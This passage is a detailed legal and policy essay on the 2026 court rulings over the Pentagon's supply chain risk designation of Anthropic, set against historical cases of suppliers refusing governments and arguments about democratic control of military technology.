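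Much of the evidence of motive came from the officials' own statements. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum repeatedly cited the company's public statements as a reason to distrust it. The announcement also came one day after Amodei's public refusal and before anyone had made the findings the statute required.

The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking out, but Lin found that it had not. The two limits had been in force for two years without raising a security concern, and the private talks had stayed respectful. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press.

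Lin also relied on the government's argument that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. She took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been designated even if it had accepted the Pentagon's term. That inference is weaker, because on 24 February Hegseth had presented the designation as the consequence of refusing the term, which implies that Anthropic could have avoided it by accepting.

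Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or a buyer. Lin thought this leniency did not apply, because a buyer doesn't need to stop other companies from trading with a supplier it has dropped. She added that the measures would fail even under the more lenient test, since they went far beyond any risk the government had identified. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to silence criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, a question Lin considered already settled.

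Lin also found a violation of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. It owed the company notice and a hearing before doing so unless there was an emergency, and Lin saw none. A hearing would probably have helped, because the memorandum's main technical claim was wrong and Anthropic could have explained that it had no means of switching off a deployed model.

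On the Section 3252 designation, Lin held that the definition covers covert acts, not a company openly stating its terms. A 2010 Senate report on the law had warned about counterfeit parts and malicious code. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary when it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". If officials could apply the label to any company they found arrogant or hard to trust, the limits Congress set would have no effect.

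Finally, Lin held that the designation was arbitrary, and the sequence of events is probably the strongest support for this. Hegseth announced his conclusion on a Friday. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the risk analysis the following Monday, although Pentagon rules assigned that analysis to the under secretary for intelligence. The record contained statements that no less intrusive measure was available, but no discussion of any. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote "I think we are very close here". By April the White House was discussing cooperation on Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using it.

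The government did not defend the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and its lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it, although Hegseth never withdrew it. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Its claims failed against agencies that had taken no action, and its claim that agencies had acted without legal authority also failed against a few that had taken only interim steps.

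### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the passages explaining how they read the statute.

The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Katsas held that a supplier manipulates a product if it shapes how the product works in a way that denies the user some function. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and its restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Katsas did not doubt that the company acted "with noble intentions", but he held that the definition does not require a bad motive.

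The wording gives this reading some support. In 2018 Congress could have reused the older definition, but it changed "an adversary" to "any person" and "subvert" to "manipulate". It had little reason to make either change if it cared only about hostile saboteurs.

Anthropic answered that it had no "kill switch" and could not alter a model once the Pentagon had it. Katsas replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and would need new versions, which Anthropic would train. This is a good reply, because a military that kept its 2026 model for years would fall behind. A supplier that cannot alter a model it has delivered therefore still has a great deal of influence over the next one.

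Lin had answered the same worry by pointing to the Pentagon's own testing. Testing cannot rule out every refusal, but that is true of every developer's models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", which applies to OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic differed mainly in that it had openly said it wanted to prevent two lawful uses.

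The majority saw that openness as a reason for concern. If a company says it will not support autonomous weapons, a buyer may reasonably wonder how its next model will behave when an officer asks for help with one. But the two limits in dispute were purely contractual. The majority reasoned from what Anthropic wrote in its contract to what it might train into a model, and that step needs more evidence than a refusal to sign and a question about the Maduro raid.

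Katsas gave that question more weight than Lin had. According to the majority, a dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's limits covered an operation abroad, and the Pentagon could not be sure that Claude would perform as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the opinion on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and causing an operation to fail.

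The majority also deferred to Hegseth on whether a milder measure would have worked. He could have let contractors keep Claude for low-risk tasks, for example, but that would have required examining every use by every main contractor. The court accepted that he could prefer "a clean break", reasoning that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

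Anthropic complained that Hegseth had skipped advance notice by claiming urgency. The court held that any mistake was harmless because the Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had declined on 3 June to change his mind. The majority also found that the need to act quickly justified hearing from the company afterwards. That is generous to Hegseth, who had already told the public "This decision is final", because it treats a hearing after the decision as roughly equal to one before it.

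The free speech claim failed on causation. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion was a serious penalty. But Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a $200 million agreement. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when the company finally rejected the contract term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults because Hegseth's post also called the refusal itself a case of "how not to do business" with the Pentagon.

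### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, so she did not reach the free speech claim. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as finding that Anthropic did fit the definition of a supply chain risk. She found that it did not.)

In the statute, "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. A general word in that position usually takes some of its meaning from the specific words before it, so Henderson concluded that "manipulate" means intentionally subversive and deceptive acts of the same kind. On that reading, the statute does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

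Her reading gives the whole list a purpose. If "manipulate" covers any deliberate choice about what a product will do, Congress hardly needed to mention sabotage, and "maliciously" adds nothing. The majority's reading would also cover much ordinary engineering that denies users a function. Developers commonly train models to decline some requests, and makers of conventional software disable features for customers who haven't paid for them.

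Henderson's argument is weakest on the change in wording between the two statutes, because her reading of Section 4713 ends up close to the older definition. But "any person" would still make the newer definition broader. For instance, an agency could act against a criminal gang that sabotages software for money without having to prove that the gang was an adversary of the United States. The employer of a careless employee would be a harder case, because she required intent.

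Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words showed which threats the law was meant to address.

Henderson also argued that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice, to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Under the majority's reading, even a developer that accepts an any-lawful-use term could be excluded if the Pentagon found this necessary, because the developer still trains its models to refuse some things.

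### Refusal or criticism?

The two rulings are easy to reconcile on what the statutes mean, because Lin interpreted "an adversary" who may "subvert" and Katsas interpreted the broader "any person" who may "manipulate". Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, but held that those conclusions did not control a case under the broader one.

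The two rulings are harder to reconcile on speech. Lin reviewed the government-wide order and the ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. But both courts had to decide why officials acted against the company, and they drew opposite conclusions from much the same history.

The judges disagreed about what had changed. Lin thought it was Anthropic's public criticism, because the company's limits had been in place for two years without trouble. Katsas thought Anthropic's final refusal was the new factor, since its public advocacy was just as old as its limits. The refusal and the criticism are almost impossible to separate, because Amodei made both in the same statement on 26 February.

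Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view of why the Pentagon acted at all. Hegseth issued it two days before that statement, and he demanded that Anthropic sign, not that it stay quiet. The scale of the response supports Lin's view. An agency that wants a contract term can buy from a supplier that will accept it. Telling the Treasury to stop using Claude, or forbidding an aircraft manufacturer to use it, does nothing to make the agency's own supply more reliable. The best reading of the evidence may be that the refusal caused the break with Anthropic, and that anger at its public stance made the penalties so broad.

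### What remains in force

| Measure | Effect | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| President's order | All agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | Military contractors do no business at all with Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
| Section 3252 designation | Exclusion from purchases for national security systems | Lin set it aside |
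| Section 4713 designation | Exclusion from the Pentagon's purchases and from contractors' work for it | D.C. Circuit upheld it |

A civilian agency can therefore buy Claude, and a defence contractor can use it for work unrelated to the Pentagon. But contractors may be more cautious. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers from Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A company that uses one AI tool throughout its business may find this easier than proving that the tool was never used on a military project. The remaining designation could thus have some of the effect of the ban that Lin struck down.

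Other technology companies also objected. The *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), published by the industry group TechNet, argued that officials may not use national security findings as a pretext in a dispute over commercial terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticised the ruling for widening the meaning of a supply chain risk and leaving contractors unsure what might count as one. Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, arguing mainly from democratic accountability.

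On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. In the California case, the government had appealed Lin's temporary March order to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

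### What a supplier is still free to refuse

Neither court held that Anthropic had a duty to serve. The D.C. Circuit did not order it to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms or suggest that refusing them was unlawful. The penalty has the opposite effect of a common carrier remedy. A court that finds a railroad wrongly refused a shipper orders it to carry the freight, whereas the designation stops a company from selling even when it wants to.

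A provider can therefore still decline a contract term and explain why in public. The Pentagon can then end the relationship and, under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, bar its contractors from using the provider's models in military work. Lin's ruling protects the provider's other business, including sales to civilian agencies, from a campaign to punish it for speaking.

A company that has never supplied the Pentagon, directly or through contractors, would lose little from being designated, while one whose products are widely used in military systems could lose billions. A provider may therefore find it safer to refuse at the start than to negotiate limits later. This discourages cautious developers from entering the market at all, which is odd for a government that wants the best models.

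The D.C. Circuit also left unclear the minimum grounds for a designation. Its majority relied on the refused term together with Claude's training, earlier refusals of government requests and the Maduro inquiry. A supplier with the same contract limits but no such history could argue that its case is different. But it would be arguing before judges who defer heavily to the Pentagon, probably after the exclusion had taken effect.

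## What happened when other suppliers refused governments?

Anthropic's refusal is too recent for anyone to know whether it will change how the Pentagon uses AI, but earlier refusals by other suppliers offer some evidence. Since 2001, companies have withheld execution drugs from prisons, rifles from police forces, call records from an intelligence agency, and computing and network services from armed forces. Their motives included opposition to the death penalty and opposition to gun control. Governments usually got what they wanted some other way, though sometimes only after a delay.

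### Drugs for executions

Most US states that execute prisoners use lethal injection, with drugs that companies make for hospitals. On 13 May 2016 Pfizer (2016) restricted sales of seven such drugs to selected buyers, who had to agree not to resell them for executions, and promised to monitor those buyers. Executions were lawful in these states, but Pfizer objected to this use of its drugs, saying it makes its products to "enhance and save the lives" of patients.

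When Pfizer blocked the use of its drugs in executions, more than 20 American and European companies had already imposed similar restrictions, and Pfizer had been the last open-market source, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Pfizer blocks the use of its drugs in executions* (2016). Dyer (2016), in *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions*, counted 25 manufacturers with federal approval to make potential execution drugs, all of which now opposed that use. The companies were not the only cause of the shortage. The EU had banned exports of one execution sedative in 2011, according to DW's *Pfizer bans use of lethal injection drugs* (2016).

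Arkansas still obtained vecuronium bromide, a paralytic made by a Pfizer subsidiary, from the distributor McKesson. McKesson complained that the state had bought it under false pretences (Michigan Public, 2017). On 19 April 2017 Judge Alice Gray barred Arkansas from using the drug. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices clear stops on lethal drug*, she found evidence that prison officials had exceeded their authority in getting it. The state supreme court lifted her order the next day, and Arkansas executed Ledell Lee that night, its first execution in nearly 12 years. McKesson (2017) said it had done "all we can do at this time to recover our product".

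Alvogen, which makes the sedative midazolam, had more success in Nevada. The state planned to execute Scott Dozier on 11 July 2018 with a drug combination that no state had tried. Alvogen sued the day before, accusing Nevada of "subterfuge" in buying midazolam through another distributor. CBS News' *Scott Dozier case* reports that Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez heard the case less than 11 hours before the scheduled execution and blocked the drug's use. She thought Alvogen had a reasonable chance of showing harm to its reputation, according to the ABA Journal. The company's objection also went against the wishes of Dozier, who had asked to die.

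Nevada's supreme court refused to suspend the ruling. It never decided the state's appeal because Dozier killed himself first. The Nevada Appeal reports that the state's midazolam was by then due to expire the following January.

McKesson in Arkansas and Alvogen in Nevada made much the same claim, that the state had obtained a drug by deceit, but only Arkansas used the drug. The Nevada order protected only Alvogen. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nevada high court denies AG request in lethal injection case* notes that Gonzalez turned down two other manufacturers. States also looked for methods that did not depend on drug companies, and in January 2024 Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas.

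### Rifles for the Los Angeles police

Ronnie Barrett's company makes .50-calibre rifles, which are powerful enough to damage vehicles at long range. In 2002, when Los Angeles was considering a ban on them, Barrett went to a city council meeting to argue against it and saw a police officer displaying one of the company's rifles in support of the ban. The police had also sent a rifle to the factory for repair.

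*What if Firearms Manufacturers Shrugged?* (Barrett, 2003) reproduces a letter of 11 December 2002 in which Barrett told the police chief that he would not sell rifles to "those seeking to infringe upon the Constitution" or service their rifles. He pointed out that private companies had supplied all government small arms since 1968, and suggested that the city might need to look after its suppliers.

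This refusal came before California's statewide ban, though some accounts present it as a reply to the ban. California still passed the ban in 2004, with an exception that let the police keep buying. Barrett then refused to serve any state agency. Catholic Online reproduces a later statement that extended the policy to New York agencies and to individual officials who had voted for such laws.

Barrett wanted to change the law, and he failed. Giffords, a gun control group, still lists the ban as California law. The police were free to own the rifles, and Barrett was not trying to stop them from using them in police work. Other companies made similar rifles, so the police probably did not have to go without.

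### Call records without a warrant

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked telephone companies for customers' call records without a court order. AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth reportedly agreed, but Qwest, which had 15 million customers, refused. The lawyer for Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said in a statement carried by The Washington Times (2006) that Nacchio had concluded the request violated federal privacy law. According to press accounts quoted by EFF, a digital rights group, Qwest's lawyers asked the NSA to seek approval from the secret court that oversees surveillance, but the agency declined.

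Qwest had reason to be cautious. In 2004 Justice Department lawyers concluded that one part of the wider programme, the bulk collection of data about internet messages, was illegal in the way the NSA was doing it. They thought the collection of call records was legally supportable, but in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute the government was by then relying on did not authorise it.

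The programme could run without Qwest. According to a leaked 2009 draft report by the NSA's inspector general, participation was voluntary, and three companies gave the agency access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the country. Qwest's refusal could still protect some of its customers' records, because no competitor held them all. But a call from a Qwest customer to an AT&T customer could also appear in AT&T's records.

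A company that had cooperated probably had more effect on the programme than Qwest did. After the *New York Times* exposed the wider programme in December 2005, the company told the agency it would prefer a court to compel its cooperation. The surveillance court signed the first order for call records on 24 May 2006. Collection continued without a break, but the order limited how many people could see the records and required more reporting to the Justice Department.

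Nacchio later claimed that the government had punished Qwest. In court papers described in ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007), he dated the request to a meeting on 27 February 2001, months before the attacks, and said the agency then denied Qwest contracts. His lawyer had earlier dated the request to that autumn. Nacchio was appealing a conviction for insider trading, and the claim helped explain why he had expected higher revenue. The trial judge had kept the evidence from the jury, so the claim of retaliation was never tested at trial and remains plausible but unproven.

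### Drone footage

In late 2017, Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to label objects in drone footage. Nobody seriously disputed that the work was lawful. When journalists revealed the contract in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. The Intercept (2019) reports that Google had told its staff the contract was worth only $9 million, while leaked messages showed that executives hoped for $250 million a year.

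On 1 June 2018 Google said it would let the contract expire the following March. It then helped the Pentagon with the handover, and another company took over the work using Google's ordinary cloud servers. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) adds that the Pentagon kept using Google's algorithms until Apple bought the new contractor in early 2020 and stopped the work.

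By then Maven had other suppliers. Data Center Dynamics reports Maven-related contracts worth $30 million for Microsoft and $20 million for Amazon. Palantir built the programme's main software platform, although Poulson, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, doubts that it simply took over from Google. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, and that the platform helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

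Google's position did not last either. After leaving Maven, it promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. The next year it accepted "any lawful purpose" terms for classified work. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal before it was final, but Google went ahead.

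One member of the Maven team has argued that Google's refusal led to deaths. He said the company's resistance delayed software that he thought would have prevented a 2021 US drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. He may be right, but it is hard to be confident. Kraus notes that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, and a better model would have saved those people only if the officers had trusted its output.

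### Satellite coverage near Crimea

Ukraine's armed forces relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. On the night of 16–17 September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their connection on the way and washed ashore.

Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage during the attack, but withdrew the claim in September 2023. Mediaite's *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military’s Access* reproduces a correction stating that coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast was already off, and that Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* quotes Musk as saying that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything".

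Ukrainians who took part gave a different account, saying the connection stopped abruptly 70 km from the target, according to Euromaidan Press' *UP* (2024). This does not rule out the corrected account, because a boat crossing an existing boundary would also lose its signal abruptly, though the two distances do not quite match.

Attacking an invader's warships is ordinarily lawful in war. Musk objected that the attack could cause a much larger conflict and that Starlink's terms prohibited offensive military use. When a Ukrainian minister appealed to him, he replied that Ukraine was "going too far and inviting strategic defeat", according to Isaacson, as quoted in Euromaidan Press. The refusal spoiled one operation, but Ukraine modified its drones and later used them against the Russian fleet.

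### An intelligence unit's cloud storage

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced that its standard terms prohibited such use and that it had hired a law firm to investigate.

On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. The company's president told staff that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers" (Smith, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). A common carrier gives up that freedom. Microsoft relied on its terms of service and did not decide whether the surveillance broke any law. It kept supplying other products to the Israeli defence ministry, as Amnesty International noted.

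By then the unit had probably moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes the *Guardian*'s finding that the unit appeared to have done so within days of the August article, and reportedly planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's decision therefore seems to have ended only its own part in the surveillance.

Microsoft's restrictions had other effects later. In June 2026 the company announced stricter human rights checks on security customers worldwide, according to the Hebrew news report *After the Storm Around the IDF and 8200* (Adelson, 2026). In October The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that the restrictions were complicating the US prosecution of a man accused of joining the attacks of 7 October 2023, because the case relied on six recordings that prosecutors needed to authenticate.

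### Substitutes, timing and visibility

The cases differ in how easily the government could replace the supplier, at what point the supplier refused, and how much of the government's use the supplier could see.

| Supplier | Substitutes | Timing | What the supplier could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug makers and McKesson | Very few by 2016 | Sales bans in advance; lawsuits days or hours before executions | Little after a distributor sold the drug |
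| Barrett | Other rifle makers | While a rifle was in for repair, then as a standing policy | Little, apart from the display at the council |
| Qwest | Other telephone companies, but not for all of Qwest's own records | Before taking part | The records requested, but not what the agency did with them |
| Google | Several technology companies | Nine months before the contract ended | The general purpose, but probably not each mission |
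| SpaceX | No close equivalent in 2022 | A limit already in place, which Musk refused to lift during the attack | Where its service was in use |
| Microsoft | Amazon and other cloud companies | While the unit was a customer, seven weeks after the press report | Storage and services used |

The number of alternative suppliers seems to matter most. Google and Microsoft each left a market that had other willing suppliers, and the work continued. The drug makers had more effect because nearly all of them refused. Pfizer's controls would have had much less effect in 2010, when prisons could still have bought from another company.

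Anthropic's position in February 2026 was closer to Google's than to Pfizer's, because other leading developers accepted the Pentagon's terms. But replacing Claude took work. CSIS reports that Claude had supplied the Maven platform's language features, and quotes Emil Michael admitting that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor". He added that this would never happen again, so a supplier that is hard to replace may be able to use that advantage only once.

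Early notice makes a refusal less dangerous and less effective. Google gave the Pentagon nine months to find replacements, and the Pentagon found them. Musk's refusal stopped Ukraine's attack because Ukraine had no time to adapt that night, and for the same reason it alarms military buyers much more than Google's does.

A supplier that cannot see how customers use its product has to find out from other people. Microsoft opened its investigation because of a newspaper article. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* quotes its president later describing evidence about the ministry's use of Dutch storage and AI services, not the contents of the calls. Anthropic could see even less of what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. SpaceX could enforce its limit without relying on Ukraine to respect the terms, because it controlled where the service worked.

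These patterns are suggestive at best. Starlink was hard to replace, the refusal came during an operation, and SpaceX controlled the coverage, so the case cannot show which mattered most. A refusal may also have achieved something even when the government found another supplier, because the replacement may have been slower, worse or more closely supervised.

Famous refusals are also a poor sample of all refusals, because they tend to become famous when employees protest, somebody sues or an operation fails. The NSA draft describes quieter ones. In one case, an internet company's chief executive agreed to help, but the company never took part because it worried about liability. The public learned of that refusal only through a leak. If an official drops an idea after one discouraging phone call, there may be no record of it.

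## Does a company's refusal undermine democratic control?

Governments usually found a way round a supplier's refusal, but many of Anthropic's critics object to the refusal whether or not it changes what the military does. They think a company that sells to the military should have no say over which lawful operations its products support. Their argument has four steps:

1. In a democracy, people whom voters can remove should decide how the state uses force.
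2. Voters can remove the president and members of Congress, but not the head of an AI company.
3. A supplier that forbids some lawful military uses takes part of those decisions away from elected officials.
4. Suppliers should therefore leave all lawful uses to the government.

Anthropic did not dispute the first two steps, and Amodei had written that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The disagreement is mostly about the third step. A company can restrict its own product without deciding what the military does, if the military can get the work done another way.

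### Luckey's argument from democracy

Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, said in March 2026 that decisions about the use of military technology should be "in the hands of the people" (Fortune, 2026). He argued that anyone who wants a defence company to go beyond what the law requires in choosing whom to work with is asking for a "corporatocracy", in which executives have "de facto control over U.S. foreign policy".

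This is stricter than the view of Thayer, who accepts that a company may decline the government's business. If a company may not restrict whom it serves beyond what the law requires, it has something close to a common carrier's duty to serve, and the government decides who its customers are.

Luckey's more practical argument is about wording. In a post that Ben Thompson quotes in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he asked what would count as "autonomous" or "defensive". For example, a navy might station a carrier group off the coast of a country that considers its presence an attack. Someone has to decide such cases, and a contractual limit gives the supplier a say. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who defended Anthropic, grants that this worry is legitimate and might justify ending the contract.

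"Lawful" needs interpreting too, though. Dean Ball, who was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI action plan but opposed its treatment of Anthropic, said on the podcast EconTalk (2026) that under an any-lawful-use term, the administration decides what is lawful until somebody stops it. Luckey could reply that this is how it should be, because officials are accountable to voters and judges. That is a fair reply, but it means vague wording was never his main objection, since he would have to object to a perfectly clear limit as well.

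Wiblin's main reply is that "believing in democracy" can mean either that elected officials decide what the state does or that private citizens must help with whatever those officials want. Luckey's argument depends on the second meaning, but most supporters of democracy accept only the first. Democracies sometimes compel people to help, for example through conscription and jury service, but they normally pass a law first.

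Elected governments had also agreed to Anthropic's limits. Ball notes that the Biden administration accepted them in 2024 and that the Trump administration kept them when it expanded the contract in 2025. Wiblin adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome such limits as a restraint on a less scrupulous successor. A new secretary is entitled to change course and could do so by ending the contract.

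Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans preferred, by almost two to one, letting AI companies limit military use of their products over letting the military use them as it pleases. This is only modest evidence, because the second option, as Wiblin describes it, is broader than the lawful use that the Pentagon asked for, and because Luckey's point is about who has authority to decide, not which decision is popular.

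### The chain of command

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made a narrower argument in its court brief about companies that are already part of military operations. O'Neill (2026) summarised the brief in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, writing that "operational control can't rest with a private permission structure". O'Neill argued that once a supplier is "materially intertwined" with military operations, the government may treat the supplier's conditions as a supply chain concern. According to Thayer, the institute argued that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

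Officials spoke in similar terms. President Trump said he would never let Anthropic "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars", according to the radio station WFMD. Emil Michael wrote on X that Judge Lin's March ruling was an attempt to upend the president's role as commander in chief, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*.

Lin had already answered Michael's point. If the chain of command was the concern, she wrote in a passage quoted by The Daily Beast, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude." Her order left it free to do that. Former senior national security officials agreed in a brief excerpted by the Society for the Rule of Law, arguing that a company may configure its products as it sees fit for lawful uses, just as the Pentagon may decline to buy them.

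Refusing a contract is different from vetoing a policy. A president's veto normally stops a bill even if most of Congress supports it, whereas a government turned down by one supplier can pursue the same policy with another's product. Anthropic's refusal deprived the Pentagon of a supplier it preferred but did not force it to give up a policy, since xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's term and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the deadline.

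Thayer prefers a complete refusal to a "private veto", but a complete refusal would have left the military without Claude for any purpose, whereas Anthropic's terms ruled out two purposes. The Pentagon's spokesman had said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in either.

O'Neill could answer that a commander can plan around a tool the army doesn't have, but not around one that may stop working halfway through a mission. That is a good reason to insist on clear terms and reliable delivery, but a much weaker one to reject Anthropic's two written limits, because the Pentagon could read them in advance and Anthropic could not switch the model off.

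Ball concedes "some truth" in the complaint that Anthropic was using private power to set public policy. He points out that the government often buys software with restrictions on its use, and that a contract for a missile does not grant "all lawful use" of it. But he thinks that if the two limits mattered so much, in 2024 Anthropic should have refused to sell the Pentagon anything until Congress wrote them into law.

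Ball's advice would satisfy Thayer, and it would have kept the military from coming to depend on a supplier with conditions. But it might put more pressure on elected officials than Anthropic's actual terms did. Anthropic restricted two uses of its product and asked nothing of Congress, whereas withholding the whole product until Congress acts would be an attempt to influence legislation.

### Thompson's argument from power

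Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called Luckey's argument good but offered his own "more basic and brutal" one. He begins with international law, which he considers fake because nobody can enforce it against a powerful state. In his view, the ability to use force is what matters, and nuclear weapons change what a state can do, which is why the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea.

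Thompson then turns to Amodei's January 2026 remark that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He argues that if AI is that powerful, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the US military, and no state will tolerate one that seeks independence from its control. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

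Wiblin accepts much of this as a prediction but objects that Thompson infers what everyone else should accept from what powerful actors will do. Wiblin is right, though Thompson is less extreme than this objection makes him sound. Thompson called the Pentagon's penalty "an extreme measure", wrote that he did not want Anthropic destroyed, and thought new laws and stronger oversight were the way to deal with AI surveillance.

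Wiblin also doubts that fear of a rival power explains what the Pentagon did. A government that believed AI companies were building something like private nuclear weapons would presumably regulate all of them, ask Congress for new powers and worry about designs leaking to China. The US government instead punished a single company over contract terms. On Thompson's theory, xAI and OpenAI would be no less dangerous for having agreed to looser terms.

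Events have not followed Thompson's two options either, since by November 2026 Anthropic had neither given in nor collapsed. It had lost its Pentagon business but was selling to civilian agencies at a discount. Thompson could reply that current models do not yet rival an army, as he said at the time, and that the choice will come when they do. But then his argument would be a forecast about later models and would not apply well to the 2026 dispute.

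Thompson also wrote that one might have hoped the telephone companies would take a stand like Anthropic's when the NSA wanted their help with surveillance. That hope is hard to reconcile with his view that executives should not decide how the state uses their products, unless he meant only illegal surveillance.

### The right to say no

The Argument's *Anthropic and the right to say no* defends the refusal without relying on Anthropic's reasons for it. If companies deserve protection only when their limits are correct, somebody has to decide which limits are correct, and in 2026 that would have been the Trump administration. The article presumes that people may sell what they like on the terms they like. Government may regulate them, but it should justify its rules and apply them equally.

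Ball makes a similar case based on private property. He summarises the government's message as a threat to destroy any company that will not do business on terms the government alone sets. When he worked in the White House, he told foreign governments nervous about American politics to think of themselves as doing business with Microsoft, not with the US government. He worries that buyers abroad, who distrust large Chinese technology companies partly because they see them as military assets, could come to see American companies the same way.

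These are good objections to the punishment. Just Security likewise argued that the penalties went well beyond the government's limited reason for them. But these objections do not show that the Pentagon should have accepted Anthropic's terms, and Ball does not claim they do.

Free societies do not let every business refuse every customer. The Argument gives a hotel that will not host immigration agents as one example of a refusal the state might punish next. But innkeepers had the clearest duty under common law to accept all comers.

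The innkeeper's duty was a general rule of law that covered every inn, whereas Hegseth's demand came from a memorandum to his own officials. No statute required AI companies to permit every lawful use, and the administration never carried out its threat to invoke the Defense Production Act.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argues that citizens owe the state only obedience to its laws. If the Pentagon found a law that compelled Anthropic to help, he says, the company should obey it, or disobey openly and accept the punishment. He would even have preferred the Defense Production Act to the designation, because forcing unwilling scientists to build a surveillance programme would have brought the government bad publicity and questions from Congress, which he thinks it should have to face.

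An elected president doesn't need a statute to ask for a contract term, and the Supreme Court said much the same about steel suppliers in 1940, so the Pentagon did nothing improper by asking. But a company that turns down an offer it is free to refuse has not defied a decision of the voters. The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the later exclusion a basis in statute, unless the full court overturns it, but the ruling did not create a duty to accept the term.

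### If one company were far ahead

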